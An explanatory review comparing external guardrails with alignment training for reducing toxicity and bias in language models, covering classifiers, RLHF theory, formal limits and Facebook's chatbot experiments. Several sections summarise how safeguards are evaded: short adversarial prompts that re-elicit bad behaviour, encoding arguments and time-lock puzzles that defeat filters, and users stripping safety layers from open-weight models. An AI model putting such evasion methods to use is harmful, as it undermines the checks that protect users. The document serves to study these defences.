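# External Guardrails and Alignment Training: How Well Each Reduces Toxicity and Bias in Language Models

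## What guardrails, alignment training, toxicity and bias are

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or word fragment) from the text so far. It learns to do this from huge collections of writing, much of it from the web, so it picks up the web's insults, slurs and stereotypes along with its grammar and facts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by giving it the first halves of sentences from web pages. For 48% of the harmless openings, the model produced at least one toxic ending in 25 tries.

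Developers have two broad ways to deal with toxicity and bias. Alignment training is any change to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or training data that is meant to make it behave more safely. A guardrail is a system outside the model that checks, blocks, replaces or steers its inputs or outputs while it is in use. *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operator can update or replace a guardrail without retraining the model. Many chatbots have both, and it is hard to tell from a polite reply which one produced it.

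### One message through a guarded chatbot

Suppose someone asks a company's support chatbot for jokes about a religious minority, and the chatbot runs on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail first checks the message against every policy the company has configured, running the checks in parallel to save time. If any check flags the message, the user gets a refusal that the company wrote in advance, and the service discards the call to the model. Otherwise the model writes a reply, and the guardrail checks that too. If it flags the reply, it substitutes the prepared refusal or, when the problem is personal data, masks the sensitive parts. Otherwise the user gets the reply unchanged. The company can also choose a detect mode, in which the guardrail records what it finds but doesn't change the text. AWS's *Options for handling harmful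 content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this mode for testing.

Other systems rewrite text, replace it or generate it again (resampling). NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, can rephrase a user's message before the model sees it (NVIDIA, *Guardrails Process*), and its output checks can edit a reply as well as block it (NVIDIA, *Guardrail Types*). The Facebook system in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) either gives a fixed, non-committal answer or changes the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics. The DeepMind system in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) generates up to four continuations and stops at the first one that a classifier scores below 0.01 for toxicity. If none passes, the system sends the least toxic of the four, so this kind of filter never refuses and will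 sometimes send text that it has itself flagged.

Many chatbots stream a reply, showing it while the model is still writing, which complicates guardrail checks. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* describes a gateway where the guardrail usually checks the stream in batches and holds each batch until it passes. If a later batch fails, the user keeps the earlier ones.

Alignment training and guardrails are controlled by different people. The model's developer does the alignment training, and a company that rents the model over the internet generally cannot undo it. That company can configure the guardrail, within limits set by the vendor. Microsoft lets all customers of its Azure OpenAI service change the severity at which filters act, but they need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* separates built-in protections against severe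 harms such as child exploitation, which nobody can disable, from adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. If an app's developer doesn't set an adjustable filter, it takes a default value, which Google's *Safety settings* lists as off for Gemini 2.5. An app built on that model may therefore have no active hate-speech filter unless its developer turns one on.

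Vendors can also change a guardrail after customers have tested it. AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters, and the updates apply automatically, so a test from the spring may not describe the product in the autumn. Anyone can download an open-weight model and control which guardrails run with it. Xu and colleagues note that these users can simply remove a separate safety layer, which they count as a drawback of the approach. Users can also retrain the weights, though that takes more effort than deleting a filter.

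### Kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrail is a list of banned words. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero, so that GPT-2 could not generate them. This method takes little compute and is easy to understand, but a model can still produce an offensive sentence from inoffensive words, and some listed words are harmless in context.

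A classifier judges a whole message and returns a score or a verdict. Its developers train it on examples that people have labelled. Xu and colleagues trained classifiers with 256 million and 622 million parameters (another name for weights), roughly a tenth and a quarter of the size of the chatbot the classifiers guarded. Some classifiers read only one message at a time, while others also read the conversation before it, which helps with replies such as "I agree" that are offensive only because of the message they answer.

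A guard model is a classifier that is often itself a language model, so the operator can state the rules in words. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Llama Guard, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters that Meta fine-tuned to sort a user's message and the chatbot's reply into categories the operator specifies. An operator with different rules rewrites the categories. Llama Guard's reliability therefore depends on how well it understands the categories, which nobody can guarantee.

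Rule frameworks organise the checks and control what happens next. In NeMo Guardrails, the operator writes the conversation rules in a small programming language called Colang. The framework turns the user's message into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), finds the stored example requests closest to it, and follows the script for that kind of request, calling a language model where the script needs one. In Guardrails AI, another framework that Dong and colleagues review, the operator specifies what counts as acceptable output and can add a toxicity classifier. If a reply fails, the framework sends the model a corrective prompt and checks the new reply.

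Steering pushes the model's word choices or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word) in a chosen direction during generation, without changing its weights. Gehman and colleagues tested both varieties. For vocabulary shifting, they learned how strongly each token is associated with toxic and with non-toxic text, then raised the scores of the non-toxic tokens before GPT-2 picked its next one. They did this by adding βW·t to the model's scores, where W holds each token's associations, t encodes the wanted direction and β, which they set to 3, is the strength of the push. PPLM ("plug and play language model") attaches a small toxicity classifier to the model's activations and adjusts those activations to lower the classifier's toxicity rating. It took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Steering needs access to the model's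 token scores or activations, so a customer who rents a closed model usually cannot use it.

### Kinds of alignment training

Data filtering removes toxic text before a model is trained. Welbl and colleagues scored a large web corpus for toxicity, removed the documents above a threshold and trained new models on the rest. They kept 85% of the documents at the mildest threshold and 22% at the strictest. Xu and colleagues filtered chat data by message and, separately, by author, removing everyone with more than 12% of their posts flagged. They warned that a model trained without abusive language may respond badly to it, for instance by repeating the user's offensive words.

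Supervised fine-tuning continues a trained model's training on examples of good replies. Gehman and colleagues did something similar when they trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text. In the "baked-in" method of Xu and colleagues, a classifier flags unsafe content in the training conversations, and the researchers replace the reply that the model should learn there with a safe one or a change of subject. The deployed chatbot then runs without the classifier. A toxicity classifier can thus be part of a guardrail or a tool of alignment training, depending on whether it runs while people are using the model.

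Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on comparisons between replies instead of on example answers. People see two or more replies to the same prompt and pick the best one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. Both methods train the model to follow the raters' preferences. If raters prefer a refusal to a slur, the model learns to refuse, and if they also prefer a refusal to a frank answer, it learns to refuse in those cases too.

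### Toxicity and bias

Most research on toxic output uses the definition of toxicity from the Perspective API, a free online classifier that Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 for moderating comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The classifier returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and can also score insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit language.

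*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that Jigsaw's instructions let human labellers mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it might drive people away, without requiring both. The classifier also judges text out of context. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher who launched some experiments with a bug in them and adds, "They should all be killed." The researcher means the experiments, but on its own the sentence reads as a threat. Toxicity is also narrower than harm, since polite instructions for making a poison are not toxic in Perspective's sense. Many guard models cover both toxicity and other harms, so a good overall score for "unsafe content" may reveal little about how well they detect rudeness or hate.

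Bias means systematic differences in how a model or a filter treats social groups. Rauh and colleagues distinguish instance harm, which is present in a single reply, such as one containing a slur, from distributional harm, which appears only across many replies. For example, the sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that makes its doctors male far more often than any other gender is biased. A filter that reads one reply at a time cannot detect distributional harm. The filter may also be biased. Gehman and colleagues cite work showing that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man".

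### The measures

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a guardrail classifies content. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a guard model with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 80 harmful messages and flags 495 harmless ones, so about six in seven of its alarms are false. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, a much smaller share of its alarms would be false. Operators can raise recall by lowering the threshold for flagging content, but this also tends to raise the false positive rate. At the "high" filter strength in AWS's service, for example, the guardrail blocks even content that it classifies as harmful with low confidence.

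Over-refusal is a false positive as the user sees it, in which either the guardrail or the model declines a harmless request. When a system has both, two quantities help separate their effects. The marginal effect of a guardrail is the change in harmful replies when an operator adds it to a given model. The guardrail share is the fraction of the system's refusals that come from the guardrail rather than the model.

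Gehman and colleagues introduced two measures of toxicity in generated text that later work still uses. The model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them all. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts, and it measures how bad the worst case is. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

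Neither measure is the chance that a single reply is toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk and each continuation were independent, a risk of 2.6% per continuation would produce GPT-2's 48%, because 1 − 0.974^25 ≈ 0.48. Both measures rise with the number of samples, as *Aya Model* (2024) notes. With ten samples instead of 25, the same 2.6% would produce only 23%. Gehman and colleagues drew ten samples per prompt for PPLM because it was so slow, which may explain some of the advantage they report for it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes the second measure, toxicity probability, as an average score across outputs, which is a different quantity.

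Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman and colleagues, and later Welbl and colleagues, read it as the probability that a text is toxic, so 0.7 signals more certainty than 0.5, not a worse insult. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real body of text. Their objection is reasonable, because the probability that a score implies depends on how common toxic texts are. On Jigsaw's set, a score of 0.9 should mean nine toxic texts for every harmless one. Where only one text in a hundred is toxic, and the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 8%. This may partly explain why Welbl and colleagues found that human raters judged most of a heavily detoxified model's remaining high-scoring outputs to be harmless.

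Researchers usually check all this against human ratings. Welbl and colleagues showed each continuation to at least three people, who marked it very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure. The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average. Human judgement is noisy too. The raters' agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human rating is also slow and expensive, and it exposes raters to a lot of unpleasant text, so studies rate hundreds of outputs by hand, while a classifier can score millions.

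### Circular scoring and the end of the Perspective API

Xu and colleagues warned in 2020 that scoring a system with a classifier is unreliable when the system itself contains one. If a filter blocks every reply that its classifier labels toxic, the same classifier will find nothing toxic in the replies that get through, however many insults it missed, and the system "will appear to be perfect", as they put it. Using a different classifier only reduces the problem, because the result then depends largely on how similar the two are. Xu and colleagues concluded that only humans should score a system with a filter, and used three judges per reply in their own comparison of filters with safety training.

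Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with their own classifier and scored the results with Perspective. The two probably make some of the same errors, because the classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw's researchers had labelled. To filter training data, they used Perspective itself because it most closely matched the eventual test. Circularity can therefore inflate the measured benefits of alignment training as well as guardrails, and in this study the training-data filter was more closely tied to the scoring than the output filter was. Hartmann and colleagues find the same circularity in much of the field, where Perspective labelled training data, filtered the text that models learned from and scored the finished models.

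Perspective has also changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* collection with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity scores from different years therefore can't be safely compared unless someone has rescored the old outputs. *Whispering Experts* (2024) avoided the problem by keeping the 25-sample measure but replacing Perspective with a fixed classifier.

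Rescoring with the Perspective API will soon be impossible. The service still runs as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw will keep it active only until December 31, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline for old comparisons but provides no way to score a new model's replies. They found no ready replacement with both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures. The open-source classifier Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity, OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, and with guard models such as Llama Guard, whoever writes the prompt defines toxicity.

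## What theory says filtering and training can each achieve

In one idealised case, filtering and training produce the same chatbot. Suppose a developer can give every possible reply y to a prompt x a score r(x,y), and trains the model to earn high scores. If nothing else counts, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring reply every time, a failure that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call distribution collapse. Developers avoid it by subtracting a penalty for drifting from the original model, so that training maximises

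average r(x,y) − β·KL(π‖π0)

Here π0 is the original model and π the trained one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the price of moving. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective is

π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that depends on the reply's score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

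If every acceptable reply scores 0 and every toxic reply scores −M, the factor is 1 for acceptable replies and exp(−M/β) for toxic ones. If the original model answers a prompt toxically 2% of the time and M is three times β, the optimal model does so about 0.1% of the time. When M is ten times β, the rate is roughly one in a million. As M grows without limit, the probability of a toxic reply approaches zero, and the acceptable replies keep their relative odds.

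A filter can reach the same result without training. It draws a reply from the original model, discards it if it is toxic, and draws again until one passes. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that this loop samples exactly from the original model's distribution, restricted to acceptable replies. This restricted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any that produces only acceptable replies. Korbak and colleagues accordingly treat fine-tuning and filtering as two ways to approximate the same target.

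Filtering and training still differ in when they use compute. If 2% of drafts are toxic, redrawing the toxic ones takes an average of about 1.02 drafts per reply. For a prompt that produces a toxic draft 99% of the time, it takes an average of 100. Training takes a lot of compute once and then adds none per reply.

### What breaks the equality

**Scoring errors.** Filtering and preference training both rely on a scorer to judge replies, but its mistakes affect them differently. If a filter misses a toxic reply, users see that reply about as often as the original model wrote it. Preference training can make a misjudged reply more common. If the reward model overrates a snide reply by 2β, the optimally trained model produces it about seven times as often as it should, relative to correctly scored replies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues,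 2026) finds that the loss from a faulty reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. Loosening the penalty (lowering β) to get more out of training therefore also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Averaging several reward models helps only with errors that they don't share.

The formula describes the best possible result, and real training falls short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared training methods with best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. They used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and prompts written to elicit harmful answers. Best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit at every level of drift. DPO and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it even after an extensive search for good settings. These results favour selection over training, but getting near the limit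 at the highest levels of drift took almost 10,000 replies per prompt, which is impractical for any chatbot operator. The reward model that chose the replies also graded them, and a person might rate them differently.

Kim and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning also cannot completely rule out any reply the original model could write, because it never sets a token's probability to exactly zero. They prove that in some cases no efficient word-by-word model can match the distribution that filtering produces, assuming P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check). In their proof, a model writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and the filter keeps only correct solutions. A trained model with the same distribution would have to compute, while still writing the puzzle, whether it had a solution, but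 toxicity is unlikely to involve problems this hard.

A milder version of the problem does affect banned words. Suppose a model begins half its replies with "What a" and half with "That's", and follows "What a" with a banned word nine times in ten. Redrawing every reply that contains the word discards most of the "What a" replies, so only about 9% of the remaining replies begin that way. If the operator instead sets the banned word's probability to zero, as Gehman and colleagues did with GPT-2, half the replies still begin with "What a", and the model has to finish many sentences that would otherwise have become insults.

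Since exact training is out of reach and pure redrawing can be slow, Kim and colleagues recommend doing both: train the model towards the target, then filter what it writes. They prove that

KL(target‖trained model) = KL(target‖filtered output) − log(acceptance rate)

Neither term on the right-hand side can be negative, so training that shrinks the left-hand side limits both the number of wasted drafts and the distortion in what users finally see.

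The formula also assumes that training finds the optimum for every prompt. In practice, the model sees a sample of prompts and must generalise to the rest. A filter checks each live reply, though its classifier also learned from a sample. Some research suggests that alignment training generalises only shallowly. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) cites work arguing that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply, and other work in which DPO taught a model to bypass its toxic knowledge without removing it.

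Most commercial guardrails send a prepared refusal, or canned fallback, instead of redrawing, which gives a different distribution of replies. On the prompt with 99% toxic drafts, redrawing eventually finds an acceptable answer, while a canned fallback refuses 99 times in 100. The fallback takes much less computation, and a safe reply is always available. It also makes false positives more visible, because the user gets an unnecessary refusal when the filter wrongly flags a harmless reply. With redrawing, the user would get another harmless reply and probably never notice the error.

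Deleting a filter from an open-weight model is easier than undoing its alignment training, but that training isn't permanent either. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes research on "elasticity", the tendency of aligned models to revert towards the distribution they had after pre-training.

### How training changes what a filter adds

Suppose 2% of a model's replies are toxic, and the operator adds a guard model that replaces whatever it flags with a refusal. The guard model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Now suppose the developer had first trained the model until only 0.1% of its replies were toxic, and the guard model is equally accurate.

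| Per 10,000 replies | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic drafts | 200 | 10 |
| Toxic drafts blocked | 180 | 9 |
| Toxic replies sent | 20 (0.2%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Harmless drafts blocked | 196 | 200 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 48% | 4% |

The guard model removes 90% of the toxic replies in both cases, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the same figure for either. But on the trained model it prevents only one-twentieth as much harm, while blocking just as many harmless replies. The number of harmless replies blocked for each toxic reply stopped rises from about one to about 22. An operator might still accept that ratio in an app for children, but it could easily be too high in an app for novelists or historians.

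This calculation overstates the filter's benefit because it assumes that recall stays at 90%. The toxic replies that remain after training are not a random sample of those the untrained model wrote. Suppose that 180 of the original 200 were blatant and the guard model caught them all, while the other 20 were subtle and it missed them all. If training then removes 99% of the blatant replies but only 60% of the subtle ones, about two blatant and eight subtle replies remain. Toxicity still falls to 0.1%, but recall drops from 90% to about 18%, so the guard model prevents about two toxic replies in 10,000 instead of nine.

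Recall should fall in this way if the reward model and the guard model tend to miss the same content. That is plausible, since developers build both from language models and often train them on similar human labels. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may make correlated errors, and the same reasoning applies to a reward model and a guard model that share a base model. If the errors are independent, recall stays the same. It could even rise if, for example, training fails mainly on strange prompts that provoke crude abuse, which a guard model would easily detect. The only way to find out which of these happens is to measure a guardrail's marginal effect on a trained model.

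### Bias that no single reply contains

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the same qualifications ask a chatbot to suggest a career. It suggests nursing to 70% of the women and engineering to the other 30%, and does the reverse for the men. The chatbot is biased, even though every reply is polite and sensible.

A filter that sees one exchange at a time cannot detect this. Imagine a second, unbiased chatbot that suggests each career to half of each group. Both chatbots will sometimes suggest nursing to a woman, and when they do, the filter receives the same text from each, so it cannot tell them apart. Blocking the suggestion would also block reasonable advice from the unbiased chatbot, while allowing it would let the bias through. More accurate classification would not help, because a single exchange does not show how often a chatbot suggests each career to each group.

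Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, make the same distinction between pointwise constraints, which every output must meet (e.g. "every text is about sports"), and distributional constraints, which apply to the outputs as a whole. They argue that methods that judge outputs individually cannot enforce a distributional constraint such as "half of the texts mention a female character."

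That criticism covers ordinary preference training as well, since a reward model also scores one reply at a time. Khalifa and colleagues get round it by measuring first. They draw many samples from the original model, estimate how common a feature is, and calculate how strongly to reweight it to reach the wanted average. The target that comes out is

p(x) ∝ a(x)·exp(λ·φ(x))

where a is the original model, φ(x) is 1 if a text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the calculated weight. They then train a model to approximate p. This has the same form as the optimum of preference training, with λ·φ in place of r/β. To raise engineering suggestions for women from 30% to 50%, λ would have to be about 0.85. Nobody could work out that number from a single reply.

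A filter could also correct the bias once someone has measured it. If it discarded four in seven of the nursing suggestions to women at random and redrew each time, the women would get an even split. But that discard rate would be based on a measurement made outside the filter, and it would go out of date whenever the developer changed the model.

A monitor could instead rerun each request with the gender changed and compare the answers. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) proves a limit on monitors for properties that depend on whether two distributions are equal, and recommends executing a second run. When replies are random, one extra run reveals little, because the biased chatbot would suggest different careers to an otherwise identical man and woman 58% of the time, and the unbiased one 50%. Telling them apart requires comparing many pairs of answers, as an audit does.

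### Formal limits on filtering

Several papers prove that perfect filters cannot exist under certain conditions. How much this matters for toxicity depends on the conditions.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that no algorithm can correctly judge, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permitted. A filter that judges code by what it does therefore cannot always be right. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones.

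Their second result covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its text on request, that the recipient may know how to reverse it when the filter does not, and that a transformed version of a forbidden text is also forbidden. Any permitted text might then be a forbidden one in another form, so the only consistent policies are to permit everything or nothing. This is a serious problem when the danger lies in information that a determined user wants to extract. It matters less for toxicity, where the harm usually comes from reading the words as written. Glukhov and colleagues give a ban on a fixed list of ethnic slurs as an example of a syntactic rule, which a filter can check by looking for a pattern.

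Ball and colleagues consider filters with limited computing time. Their main theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to set but take a long, predictable time to solve. Under these assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones. They also prove versions that hold against slower, stronger filters if the model cooperates with a malicious user, and extend the argument to some filters that rewrite prompts.

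For outputs, they show that a model can exist whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They assume that the harm depends on a standard that neither the model nor the filter can consult. If people can easily tell whether a reply is harmful, they add, an output filter is trivial to build. Most insults and slurs are much closer to that easy case, but one of their examples, subtly discriminatory business advice, is closer to the hard one.

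Ball and colleagues conclude from these theorems that external filters alone cannot make a model safe. That goes further than the proofs, which show that some unfilterable models exist but not that any deployed chatbot is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract. That is a good reason not to promise security against skilled attackers, but it gives no estimate of how often a filter fails with ordinary users.

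*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines an exact guard as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. It proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts.

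The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds. If outputs have a maximum length, as they do in every real chatbot, an exact guard exists in principle, though it may be impractical to find or run. The theorem also sets no minimum on the average error rate. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted replies as rarely as one likes, but that there is no general method for building it. They recommend that regulators ask for a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use and attack, because a ban on ever producing some kind of content may be impossible to enforce exactly.

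The theorem assumes the policy is already specified. A rule such as "block any reply that this classifier scores above 0.5" is decidable, because one can run the classifier, and a filter can enforce it perfectly. But the rule may not capture what people mean by toxicity, and circular scoring hides any such mismatch.

### Formal limits on alignment training

The best-known limit on training comes from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), which treats a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. Alignment training makes α small, but a prompt can make it large again, because the text so far changes which part is more likely to produce the next sentence.

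They assume that the two parts are distinguishable by at least d, a measure of how much evidence each sentence provides about which part it came from. If α is above zero, there is then a prompt that makes the whole model behave to within ε of its bad part, with a length in sentences of

(1/d)·(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Because of the logarithm, cutting α to a twentieth of its value lengthens the prompt by only 3/d sentences. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that d is between 5 and 20, so the cut adds at most about 0.6 of a sentence. They also estimated that d was five times larger in a model trained with RLHF than in the same model before alignment, so they conjectured that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out on purpose.

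The weak point is the assumption that a model divides into two such parts. Nobody can extract them, so Wolf and colleagues used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. Kim and colleagues observe that fine-tuning never reduces a reply's probability to zero, which supports the idea that something bad always remains but does not show that it forms a distinct part that a short prompt can bring out. Like the filtering theorems, the result concerns someone searching for a prompt that produces bad output, so a model could satisfy all the result's assumptions and still almost never insult an ordinary user.

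Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to best-of-n sampling, where choosing the best of n replies lengthens the required prompt by only (log n)/d sentences. The selector fails when all n replies are bad because it has to send one of them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a guardrail that can send a canned refusal instead.

The same gap weakens an attempt to combine the two kinds of limit. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that if training leaves harmful replies possible and a filter can examine only a limited number of drafts, some harm must get through. They tested filters on prompts about cybersecurity and other unsafe subjects. When the filter could choose among 64 drafts from a small Llama model, the share of harmful replies fell from 42% to 26%. For a much larger NVIDIA model, it fell from 24% to 9%.

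Dutt and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that the harm rate levels off above zero. But the larger model's rate was still falling at the end, from 12% with 16 drafts to 9% with 64, and they used keyword rules rather than human judgment to classify replies as harmful. Their filters also had to return one of the model's own drafts, whereas most commercial guardrails can refuse to answer. Refusing everything would bring harm to zero, so the limit for these guardrails is how many harmless replies the operator is willing to block.

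## Experiments comparing output filters with safety training on one model

Whether a filter or safety training works better in practice depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes and how close real training gets to its ideal, so researchers can't determine this from theory. They can test it by putting a filter around one copy of a model, safety-training another copy, and giving both the same prompts. Because both copies start from the same model, any consistent difference comes from the filter or the training. But each experiment compares one filter with one training recipe, at strengths the researchers chose. A stricter filter or longer training could change which one works better.

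Teams at Facebook, DeepMind and NVIDIA ran experiments of this kind between 2020 and 2022.

### Facebook's chatbot and its hostile testers

Xu and colleagues started from BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. It had learned from 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion and then from a smaller set of conversations between paid workers. The researchers paid people to hold 14-turn conversations with several chatbots and goad them into saying something offensive. They suggested open questions about sensitive topics, because existing classifiers caught plain profanity. They set aside 180 of these dialogues as a test. Each system wrote the next reply in every dialogue, and three people judged whether it was acceptable.

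The researchers used the "baked-in" method of safety training, in which a classifier finds unsafe training examples and the model learns to change the subject in those examples. They did this with two classifiers. The standard one was trained on labelled comments and conversations, while the semi-supervised one was also trained on Reddit text that an earlier classifier had labelled. They then put the same two classifiers around the original chatbot as filters that changed the subject whenever they flagged something. Within each pair, the main difference is whether the classifier works during training or while people are using the chatbot, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

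| System | Acceptable replies to hostile testers | Changes of subject in ordinary chat | Share of raters who preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 55.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Trained with standard classifier | 75.6% | 0.0% | 46% |
| Trained with semi-supervised classifier | 78.3% | 0.5% | 49% |
| Filtered by standard classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| Filtered by semi-supervised classifier | 83.9% | 0.3% | 51% |
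| Filtered by classifier trained on hostile dialogues | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |

The filters also did better on the worst replies. Judges rated 12.2% of the original chatbot's replies as ones most people would find unsafe. Training reduced this to between 7.8% and 9.4%, and filtering with the same classifiers reduced it to 3.3%.

With only 180 replies per system, two scores around 80% must differ by roughly eight percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Every method in the table beats the original chatbot by well over that margin. The standard classifier scored 11.6 points higher as a filter than as a training tool, which is also significant, but the semi-supervised classifier's 5.6-point advantage as a filter could be due to chance. These estimates treat the systems' results as independent. Since all the systems answered the same dialogues, comparing them dialogue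 by dialogue would probably detect smaller differences.

The filter probably does better because it runs the classifier on every message. The trained model has to learn from examples which messages the classifier would flag, and hostile testers look for conversations unlike those examples. Xu and colleagues didn't think the gap was inevitable. They said an important next step was to improve the training method until it matched the filters.

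Two features of the test favour the filters. They checked the user's message as well as the chatbot's reply and changed the subject if either was offensive, so 87.2% isn't the score of an output filter alone. Evasive replies also score well. In one dialogue, a tester says that old people are gross. The original chatbot agrees, while a filtered version suggests talking about the singer Gary Numan. That is the better reply, but a chatbot that always changed the subject would also score close to 100%.

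The 94.4% result needs more caution because that filter's classifier was trained on about 69,000 messages that the researchers collected in the same way as the test dialogues. The filter's 7.2-point improvement over the standard filter is probably not due to chance, since it exceeds the required margin of about six points. But the classifier's advantage was specific to this kind of conversation. Its F1 score (a combined measure of recall and of how often its flags are correct) was 80.8 on hostile dialogues, against 61.0 for the standard classifier. On an older collection of toxic Wikipedia comments, it scored slightly lower than the standard classifier, at 83.3 against 85.0. Xu and colleagues also never used it to train a chatbot. The gap between 94.4% and 78.3% therefore combines the effects of filtering and better data, which only the matched pairs separate.

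Adding a second filter for sensitive topics such as politics, religion and drugs raised the score to 96.6%, a change well within sampling error. The topic filter alone scored 73.3%.

#### Ordinary conversation

These safety methods had little effect on conversation quality. Raters read pairs of conversations, one with the original chatbot and one with a modified version, and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. But the wording of the evasive reply mattered. When the researchers trained the chatbot to give a fixed, non-committal apology instead of changing the subject, only 40% preferred it to the original, a significant loss. The topic filter alone did worse, at 37%, probably because it interrupted ordinary chat about three times as often as the standard safety filter.

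The original chatbot produced little toxicity in friendly conversations. An older classifier flagged 1.8% of its replies to contexts from polite conversations by paid workers, compared with 10.0% for contexts from Reddit. Training with the standard classifier cut both figures to 0.9%, but the trained chatbot changed the subject in 66% of Reddit contexts. Adjusting how often the model saw safety examples in training had much the same effect as adjusting a filter's threshold. At the lowest setting, the chatbot changed the subject in 0.2% of Reddit contexts, and the older classifier flagged 7.5% of its replies.

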